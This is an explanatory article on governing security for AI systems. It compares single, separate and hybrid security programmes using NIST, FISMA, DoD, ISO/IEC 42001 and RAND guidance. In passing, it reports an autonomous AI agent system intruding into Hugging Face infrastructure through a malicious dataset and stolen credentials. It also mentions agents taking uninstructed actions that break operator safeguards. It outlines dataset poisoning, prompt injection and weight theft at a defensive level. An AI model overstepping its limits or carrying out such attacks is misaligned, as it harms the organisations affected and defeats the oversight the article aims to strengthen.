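# Centralised and distributed security programmes for AI systems

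## What a security programme is and three ways to divide authority over it

A security programme is the set of policies, people, money, safeguards and reviews by which an organisation protects its information and computer systems. Large organisations generally have one, led by a chief information security officer (CISO). The Federal Information Security Management Act requires each US federal agency to develop, document and run a programme for the whole organisation. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards and guidelines that go with that law, and its vocabulary is widely used outside government.

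An organisation that builds or uses AI can extend its existing security programme to cover AI, or set up a separate one with its own staff and rules. It can also leave security to the teams that run each system and hold them to a few shared rules. These options differ both in how much one programme covers and in who has the authority to decide within it. People often conflate the two by treating the options as points on a single scale from central to local.

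### Controls and control gaps

A control is a safeguard that somebody can check, such as a setting that lets only six named engineers open a folder. An assessor can test that setting by logging in as someone else and trying to open the folder. A promise to take security seriously is not a control, because it can't be tested in this way. NIST's *Managing Information Security Risk* (SP 800-39, 2011) defines a control's effectiveness as the extent to which it is "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

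A control gap is a control that is missing, badly designed or not working. Suppose a company keeps model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, in a folder, and a thief copies them. The company may never have restricted access to the folder, it may have given access to a group that includes half its staff, or a software update may have switched off a sound restriction. The thief gets the model in each case, but the repair differs, and so may the person who has to make it. Auditors record such gaps and track them until someone closes them or formally accepts the risk.

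Some controls protect many systems at once, such as a company-wide login service that one team runs and every other system relies on. NIST calls these common controls and says that the systems "inherit" them. The team that provides a common control has to get it assessed, write a plan for fixing each weakness, and make the results available to the owners of the systems that depend on it. Those owners need the results because a weakness in the login service affects every system that relies on it, even if the system's owner has made no mistakes.

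### The four parts of an AI system

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, divides an AI system into data, model, platform and environment (the infrastructure of networks, computing and storage). It treats the four as a complete set, so an organisation must deal with any given risk in at least one of them. In most sizeable organisations, different teams run the four parts.

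Data here means whatever a developer uses to train or tune a model, and a data engineering team usually gathers and stores it. The characteristic attack is poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in a dataset so that the model learns from it. The US National Security Agency explains, in guidance written with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, that some large public datasets point to material on websites whose domain names have lapsed (NSA, 2025). Whoever buys such a domain controls what the next person downloads from it. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in some. The remedy is for the curator to attach a hash to each item, a short code that changes if the item changes, and for the person downloading it to check the hash and discard anything that fails.

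A research or machine-learning team usually looks after the model itself. The most obvious attack is theft of the weights. Google's *Why SAIF?*, an introduction to the company's Secure AI Framework, lists this as "model exfiltration" among the risks specific to AI. Kressel and colleagues describe a less obvious attack, in which someone uses well-chosen queries to extract sensitive records from a model. If a model changes after exposure to such records, its owner has to assume that it now contains them and may reveal them, so the model needs the same protection as the records.

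An IT operations or cloud team is normally responsible for infrastructure, and the attacks on it are mostly old ones. For example, an intruder steals a credential, which is a secret that a person or program uses to prove its identity, and uses it to move from one machine to the next. This kind of attack doesn't depend on AI, though the machines may hold a model that was very expensive to train.

The platform is the software around the model, including the application through which people use it, and product engineers tend to build and run it. One well-known attack is prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text a language model reads. The attacker fools the model, but the damage depends on the application. *SAIF in the real world*, a Google Cloud paper by Chuvakin and Stone, compares an in-house assistant that summarises documentation for new staff, a chatbot open to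 the whole internet, and a customer-service agent that can cancel orders and buy replacements. All three are open to prompt injection, but the risk is higher for the public chatbot than for the in-house assistant, and highest for the agent, because its mistakes have consequences outside the conversation.

This division is one of several in use. Chuvakin and Stone use nearly the same four parts but write "application" where MITRE has "platform". *Baseline Security Controls*, from the American policy research institute RAND, also uses four parts, which are algorithms, computing power, data and people. It includes people because staff with privileged access can compromise any of the other three. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST draft from November by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals,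 capabilities and knowledge.

The MITRE division is still the most useful one for a question about organisation, because it roughly matches how employers divide their staff. It also separates what is familiar to conventional security teams from what is new. Google's *SAIF risk map components* notes that code, infrastructure and applications are common to all software development, while AI adds the complications of data, training and models. A conventional security team can therefore expect to know about half of an AI system fairly well.

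### One weakness across all four parts

In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*, the attack began with a malicious dataset in the company's data-processing pipeline. The security company Elastic described the later steps using Hugging Face's reconstruction of more than 17,000 attacker events. The dataset exploited the software that processed it, first to read files it should not have reached and then to run code. The intruder then collected credentials and used them to move through several clusters of machines.

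A weakness in how one piece of platform software handled data became an infrastructure problem within a few steps. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. The company still had to check those models, because an intruder with working credentials on several clusters may well be able to reach models too.

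Four teams in an organisation might each run one part of this chain. The data team lets the file in, the platform team writes the software that opens it, the infrastructure team decides how far a stolen credential reaches, and the research team has the most to lose. Each team could judge the risk in its own part tolerable. Somebody has to be able to see the whole path and order a change anywhere along it, and organisations differ in who holds that power.

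### Centralised, decentralised and hybrid governance

An appendix to SP 800-39 describes three ways to distribute "authority, responsibility, and decision-making power" over security. They are intended for government departments with bureaus and corporations with business units, but they apply just as well to organisations with research groups or product teams.

Under centralised governance, central bodies hold all of that power. They set policies and procedures for everyone and make the decisions on risk. This gives the organisation consistent rules, so every laboratory has the same rule about who may read model weights. However, the units lose autonomy, and the arrangement needs strong, well-informed leadership at the centre. For AI, it may be harder to find leadership that is well informed than leadership that is strong. A central body that does not understand how researchers use a training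 cluster can impose the same wrong rule on every laboratory.

Decentralised, or distributed, governance gives each unit the power to write its own policies and decide on its own risks. This suits an organisation whose parts do very different work under different conditions, but it makes the organisation as a whole less consistent. A team that publishes open models and a team that handles medical records can each have rules that make sense for them, but an auditor who visits both will find two sets of rules and quite possibly two ideas of what counts as serious.

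In a hybrid arrangement, a central body decides what affects the entire organisation, and the units decide what is particular to their own work. NIST gives shared infrastructure and common security services as examples of central matters. Microsoft, which has appointed deputy CISOs for its main divisions under a single CISO, works roughly like this. Unlike the other two arrangements, a hybrid needs strong, well-informed leaders both at the centre and in the units. It also delivers consistency only in the matters the centre decides. Someone must determine which decisions are central and which are local, and for AI this is not always easy. For example, a choice of training data can seem purely local but affect other units if the data carries an attack into shared machines.

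NIST names no best model and says the right one depends on an organisation's mission or business needs, its culture and size, how widely its operations, assets and people are spread, and how much risk it is willing to tolerate. NIST also advises that security governance should match the way the organisation governs other things, such as its information technology. That advice implies that a university whose faculties buy and run their own computers would struggle to impose fully centralised security. The appendix is less than two pages long and contains no data. It is a useful record of how experienced officials from the civil, defence and intelligence parts of the US government saw the trade-offs, but it is not evidence that any one arrangement leads to fewer breaches.

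### Passing risk without consent

Under decentralised governance, one unit could transfer a risk to another without the second unit's informed consent. NIST says in the appendix that units should share information about risk to prevent this.

A team can easily impose a risk on others by accident. For example, a data team might download a large public dataset and skip the hash check because it slows things down. To that team, the risk looks like a few bad records in a very large collection. But the research team trains a model on the dataset, and the product team releases the model to customers. If someone has poisoned the data, those two teams suffer most of the harm, though nobody consulted them about the risk. NSA points out that bad data can compromise both the models trained on it and any later models built on top of those.

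NIST wants units to inform the parent organisation too, since one unit's decision may affect the whole. A more recent draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), recommends making this routine by having organisations within a larger enterprise record their technology risks in registers, which then feed a risk profile for the whole enterprise. Senior leaders can then see the risks that units are taking, but this does not by itself give the research team a veto over the data team. For that, someone needs the authority to keep the dataset out of training until the check is done.

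### Scope, authority and execution

Anyone setting up a security programme has to decide its scope (what it covers), who has authority (to set the rules and decide which risks to accept) and who handles execution (the daily work of configuring, testing and repairing controls). These three choices can vary almost independently, and people use "centralised" to describe any of them.

The roles that SP 800-39 sets out for federal agencies allow an agency to have a single security programme but dozens of people with the power to accept risk. The chief information officer helps to ensure that the programme covers every system in the agency and that security reporting is centralised, but does not necessarily decide whether a particular system is safe enough to run. That decision belongs to an "authorising official", typically an executive who oversees the system's budget or is responsible for the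 work it supports. This official can refuse permission to operate a system or halt one that is already running. Where several such officials have a stake in one system, they must reach an agreement and document it in the system's security plan.

Execution can also be assigned separately. An authorising official may delegate almost everything to a representative, including approving the security plan, overseeing repairs and assessing risk. The only exception is the decision to authorise the system, along with the signature that accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf. Only a government employee can be an authorising official, whereas the assessor who tests the controls can be an individual, a group or an organisation.

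Data ownership complicates authority further. Under the same guide, the owner of a body of information sets the rules for its use and keeps that responsibility after sharing it, and a single system may contain information from several owners. Kressel and colleagues warn that a model can absorb the records it learns from. A model trained on the files of three departments may therefore be subject to three sets of rules, none written by the team that built it.

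An organisation that has decided what its security programme covers has therefore decided very little about who has authority over it. In the preliminary NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and offer considerations about AI to add to it. An organisation could follow their suggestions and let its CISO make every decision on AI risk, or let each head of research make those decisions. The examples below are invented but plausible.

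| Arrangement | Scope | Authority | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme, distributed authority | All systems, AI included | Each division head decides for that division | A central security team serves every division |
| One programme, hybrid authority | All systems, AI included | The CISO decides on shared infrastructure, divisions on the rest | Central and divisional staff |
| Separate AI programme, centralised authority | Models, training data and training clusters | One executive decides everything | Engineers inside each research team |

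The separate AI programme in the last row is the most tightly centralised of the three, though on an organisation chart it would look like a step away from central control. It would not be fully separate, because its engineers would probably still log in through the company's ordinary login service and be exposed to any gap in it. The AI programme could also expose the rest of the company, since Microsoft warns in its guidance on AI risk assessment that poorly secured AI systems raise the risk to an organisation's entire IT environment. The executive in charge of the AI programme and the CISO in charge of everything else could each pass risk to the other, so they would need a way to ask each other first.

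## The case for one programme covering everything

Supporters of a single programme point out that if one executive runs security for the whole organisation, including AI, there is no second programme to pass risk to. They also expect a single programme to find systems that two would overlook, weigh all risks against each other, and save teams from testing the same safeguard twice. US government guidance on AI security largely assumes this arrangement. The Department of Defense, for example, puts AI through the same approval process as its other systems.

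### One inventory and one risk register

A security team can't protect a system it doesn't know about, so a programme normally keeps an inventory. A separate AI programme would need its own, and somebody would have to decide which systems belong in it. That was easier when AI meant a few research projects, but now a supplier can add a model to email or accounting software in a routine update. Megas and colleagues warn that systems containing AI may not be straightforward to identify, especially those bought from another company. *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), published by the training company SANS Institute, states that it is becoming difficult to find any useful business product that does not use AI.

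If they are right, an inventory of AI systems alone would either list most of what the organisation owns or miss much of it. In a single inventory, the model is an extra detail about a product already listed. For AI tools that help defend a network, Megas and colleagues suggest recording each tool's models, access keys, agents, data, connections and permissions.

The argument for a single risk register is that it helps an organisation spend money on its most serious risks. A risk register lists what could go wrong, how likely and damaging it would be, and who is responsible for dealing with it. Suppose a company can afford to fix the access rules for either its customer database or its model weights this quarter, but not both. With both risks in one register, one person can compare them. With two programmes and two budgets, each programme fixes its own worst problem, even if the second-worst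 problem in one is far more serious than anything in the other. Witte wants organisations to combine their registers partly so that technology risks get suitable oversight and resources from senior leaders. Megas and colleagues apply the same idea to AI, advising organisations to fit it into their existing risk management and governance structures.

AI risks are hard to compare with other security risks. Megas and colleagues write that AI systems are generally less predictable than other software, so the methods for calculating and ranking their risks differ. A company can estimate the risk of stolen laptops from years of losses, but it probably has no such record for manipulated models. A single register would therefore mix fairly reliable estimates with guesses. Senior leaders would still see both risks at once, which they would not if two departments kept separate registers.

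### Inherited controls and reused assessments

The saving in work comes mainly from common controls, which many systems inherit. The US Department of Defense relies on them in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), which treats an AI system as a model plus an "infrastructure layer", the computing that hosts the model and provides security functions around it. The infrastructure needs an authorisation to operate, which is formal permission from an authorising official, but the model does not need its own. The model's team puts it through a narrower process called Assess Only and adds the results to the infrastructure's security file. The file then records where the model came from, how its developers trained it, and what the scans and security tests found. An assessor reviews the combined file before the authorising official decides.

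Adding a model to an approved system doesn't usually require a new authorisation. The authorising official makes the final decision, and DoD expects a new authorisation if the model changes the system's level of risk.

Suppose ten models run on one computing cluster, each needs 100 controls, and the cluster provides 70 of them. Assessing every model from scratch would take 1,000 checks. If the models inherit the cluster's controls, assessors check those 70 once and the other 30 for each model, for a total of 370 checks. The proportion of inherited controls will vary in practice, and a model that runs on its own machines may inherit very few.

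Inheriting protection from the infrastructure only works if the model's developers know what they are inheriting. DoD wants data scientists, and the security staff who work with them, to see what weaknesses others have found in the infrastructure and what protection it actually gives the model. Otherwise a research team may believe the cluster encrypts the model's weights when nobody has switched encryption on.

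DoD saves further work through reciprocity, in which one part of the department relies on another's assessment. If one office has already approved an AI system, an official elsewhere who wants to use it reviews that office's evidence and decides whether the evidence fits the new use. This avoids repeating the tests, but the first office has to share its results, and DoD warns that failing to share them will hold back rapid adoption of AI.

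### Work that crosses team boundaries

The attack on Hugging Face moved from a dataset to the company's credentials and then across its clusters. A single programme can assign someone to watch an entire path like this. It can also coordinate repairs, which matters because fixing one part of an AI system can damage another. Under the DoD guide, system administrators must fix any high or critical weakness they find in the infrastructure, and the AI team must then retest the model in case the fix has affected how it runs. Two separate programmes could follow the same rule, but only if the administrators reliably told the model's developers about each change.

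A single programme also helps with monitoring. An AI system may query databases and contact other machines in ways that look like an intrusion. DoD requires a written agreement when an AI system exchanges information with systems outside its own boundary. One purpose is to stop the department's defenders from mistaking the AI for an attacker, which a security operations team would be quite likely to do if it didn't know about the system.

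One programme can cover everything without one person making all the decisions. DoD's cybersecurity programme covers the whole department, but much of the authority within it is distributed. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate from AI, within the department's policies, and can adjust the guide to its own mission. DoD also limits the guide's coverage by not applying it retroactively to systems already in operation, though it expects organisations to use it in their annual control reviews and when they upgrade those systems.

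### What FISMA requires

Section 3554(b) of title 44 of the US Code, part of the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), requires each US federal agency to run a single security programme. The programme has to cover the information and systems that support the agency's operations and assets, including those that a contractor or another agency provides or manages. The provision makes no exception for AI, so an agency that processes benefit claims with a language model rented from a company must cover that use in its programme.

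The section also requires an agency's programme to include periodic risk assessments, security training, and tests of policies, procedures and practices at least once a year. Paragraph (6) adds a process for "planning, implementing, evaluating, and documenting remedial action" on deficiencies. This process covers a gap in the protection of a model just as it covers a gap in the payroll system.

DoD applies this directly to AI. A system owner may depart from standard controls that don't suit an AI system, but must document each departure in the security plan. If a departure leaves an unmitigated risk, the owner must track it in a remediation plan until it is closed. If a team can't fix serious scan findings before deployment, the authorising official can either refuse to authorise the system or allow it to run and record the reasons and the remaining risk in the plan.

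FISMA provides for subordinate plans for particular networks, facilities and systems, so an agency need not run all its AI security from one office. It could have a detailed AI plan with its own specialists, provided that the plan sits within the agency-wide programme. FISMA does not require private companies to have a single programme for their own systems, so for them the argument for one depends on its practical merits.

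### Adding AI to the Cybersecurity Framework

Many organisations outside government structure their programmes around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that a good programme should achieve. NIST groups them under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 (Megas et al.) keeps the whole list and notes what AI changes about each outcome, if anything.

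They do this for three purposes, which they call Secure (protecting an organisation's own AI systems), Defend (using AI to protect the organisation) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). They propose a priority for every outcome under each purpose, from 1 for the most urgent to 3 for "foundational". They admit that these ratings are subjective and based on expert judgement and observations from the field.

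The additions are often small. One Govern outcome is that people know their security roles and responsibilities, and for AI the authors add that a human should be responsible for an AI system's actions. One Identify outcome is an up-to-date picture of the organisation's network traffic. To protect AI systems, they suggest sorting this traffic by whether it comes from the organisation's staff, its ordinary automated processes, its AI tools, or outside. A security team that already separates staff traffic from automated traffic would need to add one category.

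The phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" marks outcomes where AI is judged to need nothing special, so the existing programme is enough. Under Secure, it appears for 11 of the 21 Govern outcomes that don't concern suppliers. Such outcomes can still be important. Managing the risks from a supplier over the course of the relationship gets top priority under Secure, although the method is considered largely the same with or without AI. Identifying weaknesses, by contrast, gets top priority because AI brings new kinds, such as inputs that an attacker has crafted to make a model fail.

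A CISO could use the profile as a checklist of amendments to a programme that already follows the framework. It would be much less useful to a young AI company with no programme, because Megas and colleagues assume the ordinary practices are already in place. The profile also describes outcomes in general terms, so an organisation still needs controls, which are instructions that an engineer can carry out and an auditor can check.

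### One control in the overlay outline

NIST's main list of controls, SP 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls and control enhancements, and nobody applies all of them. An organisation rates the harm a security failure in a system would cause as low, moderate or high, then starts from the baseline, which is the set of controls NIST recommends for that rating. An overlay then adjusts this set for a particular kind of system.

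NIST is writing overlays for five AI use cases. Four are for organisations that use AI as a generative assistant, a predictive model, a single agent, or several agents working together. The fifth is for AI developers. In January 2026, NIST published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. The outline gives two examples, a company that analyses sensor data to predict when machines will fail and an employer that uses a model to screen job applicants.

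To build the overlay, NIST (2026) matches the attacks on AI in its taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. It then marks the controls an organisation should already have, assuming the system is rated moderate and the organisation has implemented the moderate baseline. Finally, it tailors the controls to the particular use.

Take RA-05, Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning. In the general catalogue, this control tells an organisation to scan its systems for known weaknesses and leaves a blank for how often. The outline deals with it as follows:

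1. **Baseline.** RA-05 is in the moderate baseline, so the organisation should already be scanning its servers and applications.
2. **Life-cycle phase.** NIST can assign a control to model training, deployment or maintenance, or mark it as continuous. It marks RA-05 as continuous.
3. **Assumption.** The AI team can build on scanning processes and tools that the organisation already has.
4. **Blank filled in.** The organisation should scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that it sets according to risk.
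5. **Added guidance.** The organisation should consider how to adapt its scanning to machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, computing resources that come and go, and the files that make up a model.
6. **Attacks.** The entry ends with the codes of two attacks in NIST's taxonomy, so that a reader can look up what the control is meant to counter.

The fourth step makes the most practical difference. Suppose a company scans everything on the first of each month and retrains its maintenance model on the third, with new versions of several libraries. Those libraries could run unscanned for four weeks under the old schedule, whereas the retraining would trigger a scan under the overlay if it counts as a significant change. An auditor could check this by comparing the retraining date with the date of the next scan.

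The fifth step leaves more to the organisation, because NIST does not name a tool that can find weaknesses in a model. A scanner made for ordinary servers may not produce any useful information about one. DoD tells its teams to use AI-specific scanning tools, but says these do not yet replace ordinary scanners on the infrastructure. The organisation can therefore keep its existing process, but needs at least one new tool.

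Other controls in the outline rely more on systems the organisation already has. One is least privilege (AC-06), which means giving each user only the access the job requires. NIST expects that an AI system may be able to use the organisation's existing identity management system for this. The AI-specific advice is to give training pipelines and other automated services their own identities, and to limit each to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

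An overlay can also add controls from outside the baseline, and six of the eleven worked examples do. One of the six covers data theft across a system's boundary, and NIST applies it once a model is in use. According to the outline, theft may do less harm during training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. That may be reasonable for a company predicting pump failures, but it would be a poor assumption for a developer whose unreleased model is its most valuable asset. This is one reason to have a separate overlay for developers.

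### Status and new names

Neither NIST project had produced a final document by early December 2026. An executive order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", so the Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile, and the overlays are now the Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. NIST has not altered the documents it had already issued, so the December 2025 profile and January 2026 outline keep their old titles.

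When NIST announced the preliminary profile, it planned to release an initial public draft in 2026. It took comments until the end of January and held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments".

The overlays appear to be behind schedule. NIST had planned to release public drafts of the introductory volume and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. In early December, the project's home page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the January outline. An organisation can borrow ideas from either draft, but it would be premature for an auditor to treat them as a settled standard.

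### The risk of treating AI as routine

The main objection to a single programme is that its staff may treat AI as one more application. They would check the passwords, encryption and software updates, record a pass, and miss how a model differs from other software. Much of the evidence for this comes from the same bodies that recommend extending existing programmes. Megas and colleagues write that weaknesses in AI tend to be harder to find, verify and diagnose than those in other computer systems. Some are inherent in the model or its training data, so there may be no update that fixes them.

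AI agents add a problem that a conventional security programme may not look for. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), joint advice from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks through limits or safeguards set by its operator. By definition, no attacker is directing the agent, so a security team trained to look for intruders might see only an authorised program using credentials that colleagues had issued.

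Supporters reply that a single programme can be extended rather than left unchanged. NIST, NSA and CISA acknowledge that agents raise "novel considerations", but they build their ten practices on the Cybersecurity Framework and NIST's existing guide to incident response. Some practices, such as preserving evidence and informing the people affected, would be familiar to any security team. Others are more specific to AI, such as verifying that an agent is properly contained before letting it resume work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, lists an update to the existing incident guide among the main tasks ahead, along with possible new resources for model developers.

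NIST's method for building its overlays supports the same reply. NIST starts from a list of attacks on AI and looks for a control in SP 800-53 to match each one, which shows where the catalogue has no suitable control. It has asked reviewers to propose new controls for those gaps. A security team that started from its existing checklist and asked which items apply to AI would be much less likely to notice what was missing.

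This is a good answer to the claim that a general programme can't deal with new risks. It is less convincing on whether one will in practice, because somebody still has to understand the new material and have the power to act on it. Abugharbia and colleagues advise organisations to bring AI into their existing information security management system (the policies and processes that make up a security programme). They give this advice under conventional controls, which are only one of their eight categories. Another category covers techniques that AI engineers apply while developing a model, such as training it on hostile inputs so that it learns to resist them. A CISO can't add these to a programme without the engineers' cooperation or some authority over their work. On governance, the SANS paper allows either a new board for AI or a place for AI on an existing board's agenda.

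Timing is also a problem. The January outline relies on the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, but the edition that NIST (2026) released for comment in November focuses on agents. NIST plans to publish the overlay for predictive AI first and the one for agents last. An organisation that extends its programme to agents now will have to work out many of the controls itself, and it will need people who understand agents to do this, whichever programme employs them.

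## The case for a separate programme for AI

Supporters of a separate programme want AI specialists to have their own staff, budget and rules, and no other duties. They doubt that it is enough for an organisation to hire such specialists into its existing security department. AI is open to attacks that ordinary tests don't look for, and many security teams have little experience of them. A few assets, above all the weights of the most capable models, also need protection so strict that a company could hardly function if it applied the same rules to everything.

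The case for a separate programme has a broad and a narrow version. In the broad version, all of an organisation's AI has its own management system, usually one that follows the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. In the narrow version, most AI stays in the existing security programme, but model weights come under a much stricter regime.

### Attacks that ordinary tests miss

A conventional tester might type a fragment of database code into a web form and check whether the application runs it. Because a prompt injection can be an ordinary English sentence, an application can pass this test and still be vulnerable to one. *How to Build an AI Security Program*, a guide from the trade publication SC Media, lists two more attacks that such tests miss. An attacker can steer a model's decisions by controlling the information it receives, or get an agent to use a legitimate tool in an unintended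 way.

Agents also have their own supply chain. FDD (2026), an American research institute, reports that the security company Koi.ai examined about 10,700 add-ons, known as skills, in an open-source marketplace for AI agents and found 824 that were unauthorised or harmful. These gave their creators access to everything the agent could reach. A security team that vets browser extensions would understand the danger, but only if it knew that staff were installing skills.

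*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field. They are evidence of neglect, but they don't show whether a separate team would have done better.

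The argument for a separate budget is that it protects the specialists' time. Suppose a security department has 40 staff, two of whom understand machine learning. When ransomware hits the payroll system, their manager will probably put both on it, and the review of the new customer-service agent will wait. A separate programme would keep them on the review. That helps AI security but not necessarily the organisation, because the payroll system may be the more urgent problem.

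SC Media's guide recommends less separation than its title suggests. It says an AI security programme is not an extension of existing application testing, but most of the programme's six components extend something the organisation already has. Staff use AI through the company's existing login system, managers review AI permissions on the same schedule as other privileged access, AI risks go into the enterprise risk register, and the new tests run alongside the traditional ones.

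### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. ISO (2023) describes it as the world's first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can adopt it.

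The standard follows a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting:

1. **Scope.** The organisation decides what the management system covers. This can be one part of a larger body, so a research division could have its own.
2. **Leadership.** Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign roles and authority.
3. **Planning.** Staff assess the risks of the organisation's AI and choose controls to treat them. They also carry out an AI system impact assessment, which considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society.
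4. **Operation.** Staff put the controls into practice and repeat the assessments as things change.
5. **Checking.** The organisation monitors the results, conducts internal audits and reports to senior managers, who review the whole system.
6. **Improvement.** When someone finds a failure to meet a requirement, the organisation corrects it.

An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation need not adopt them all, but Mohandas explains in a post for the professional association WiCyS that it must justify each inclusion or exclusion in a Statement of Applicability. For example, a company that only buys AI products might leave out some of the controls on developing models, and an auditor could then judge whether its reason was good.

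Certification is voluntary. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), accredited bodies issue certificates that typically last three years, with a surveillance audit every year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate attests to a documented, audited process for managing AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a paper on AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, notes that the standard sets no technical security levels for a system's components. A developer could in principle hold a certificate while half its staff had access to the model weights, provided it had assessed and accepted that risk.

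Security is also only one of the standard's subjects. ISO/IEC (2023) list it with safety, fairness, transparency, data quality and the quality of AI systems. An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 to get a separate security programme for AI will instead get a governance programme of which security is one part.

### Running it with ISO/IEC 27001

Many companies already follow ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Both standards have the same clause numbers and titles and much of the same text, because ISO and IEC use a common structure for management systems. They differ in what they are meant to protect. Advisera's *How to integrate ISO 42001 and ISO 27001*, a guide from a training company, compares them in detail:

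| | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | The organisation's information | Individuals and society |
| Typical risk | Someone steals, alters or blocks access to data | A system is biased, or nobody can see how it reaches decisions |
| Listed controls | 93, in four groups | 38, in nine groups |
| Typical evidence | Access logs, firewall settings, backup records | Reasons for using AI, design choices, records of human oversight |
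| AI system impact assessment | No equivalent | Included |

A model that screens job applicants could therefore satisfy every security control and still treat some applicants unfairly. This is a good reason to have staff who review AI for problems other than security, but a much weaker reason to move AI security out of the security team.

Advisera recommends a single set of documents and processes for leadership, staff support, internal audits, management reviews and corrective action. The risk assessments can follow the same method, but their results will differ. No control is identical in the two standards, though several are similar enough to combine. For example, if a company stores its security logs and AI logs together instead of splitting them between two programmes' teams, its staff can more easily tell whether a model is behaving strangely because someone tampered with it or because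 of an unintended bias.

An organisation can also have both systems audited together. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which sets the rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers multiple management systems. *ISO 42001 and ISO 27001 Integration*, a guide from the compliance company Bastion, lists lower certification costs and less disruption among the benefits. The auditors still need to understand AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets specific requirements for their technical competence.

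ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for the broad version, supports specific measures for AI but not a separate programme. It recommends that each organisation build its AI management system into the way it is already run, and concentrate on what is unique to AI. Kothuri (2025), in *Complement ISO 42001*, a presentation for the British certification company BSI, notes that an annex to the standard gives guidance on integration with other management systems. *How to integrate ISO 42001 with your existing management systems* (2026), by the consultancy ISO Quality Services, likewise advises companies to extend the governance they have.

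Bastion suggests keeping the security and AI management systems separate in some cases, such as when very different units run them, when they cover very different things, or when an organisation wants to introduce them in phases. The last reason is practical and temporary. The first is more problematic, because units that work apart are also the most likely to pass risks to each other without noticing.

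### Where one programme stops and the other starts

In 2023, Samsung employees pasted confidential source code and meeting notes into public chatbots. A company could treat this as a leak of company data or as misuse of an AI tool. If it has separate security and AI programmes, the manager of each might reasonably expect the other to have written the rule against it.

Pötsch (2024), in *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, finds that ISO's standards do not clearly define the border between an information security management system and an AI management system. He draws one himself by checking the parts of typical AI systems against the detailed security catalogue of the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. He finds that the catalogue's existing modules on backups, cloud services, outsourcing and general software can be used for AI, and he proposes four new modules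 for the rest, on AI governance, data, models and platforms.

All four would belong to the security system. The AI management system would build on them and cover matters such as transparency and data quality, some of which lie outside a CISO's responsibilities. The proposal is for one country and Pötsch did not test it in an organisation, but the division is sensible. The people responsible for AI governance would decide whether the company should use a model to screen applicants, and the security team would stop outsiders from tampering with it.

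### RAND's five security levels

The narrow version has nothing to do with fairness or transparency, only with stopping the theft of weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out what this would take in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that has given the field much of its vocabulary. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and defined five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand:

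| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The levels apply to individual assets, so a developer could protect its best model at SL4 and its staff canteen's website at SL1. The main attraction of the narrow version is that the company takes on the expense and inconvenience of strict security only where a theft would be disastrous.

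In 2026 two projects extended the five levels, which nobody has replaced. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the first, the SL5 Task Force, as a non-profit project that brings together AI developers, chip providers, data centre operators and security officials. In March the Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of a standard for the top level. The draft is designed for defence against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to.

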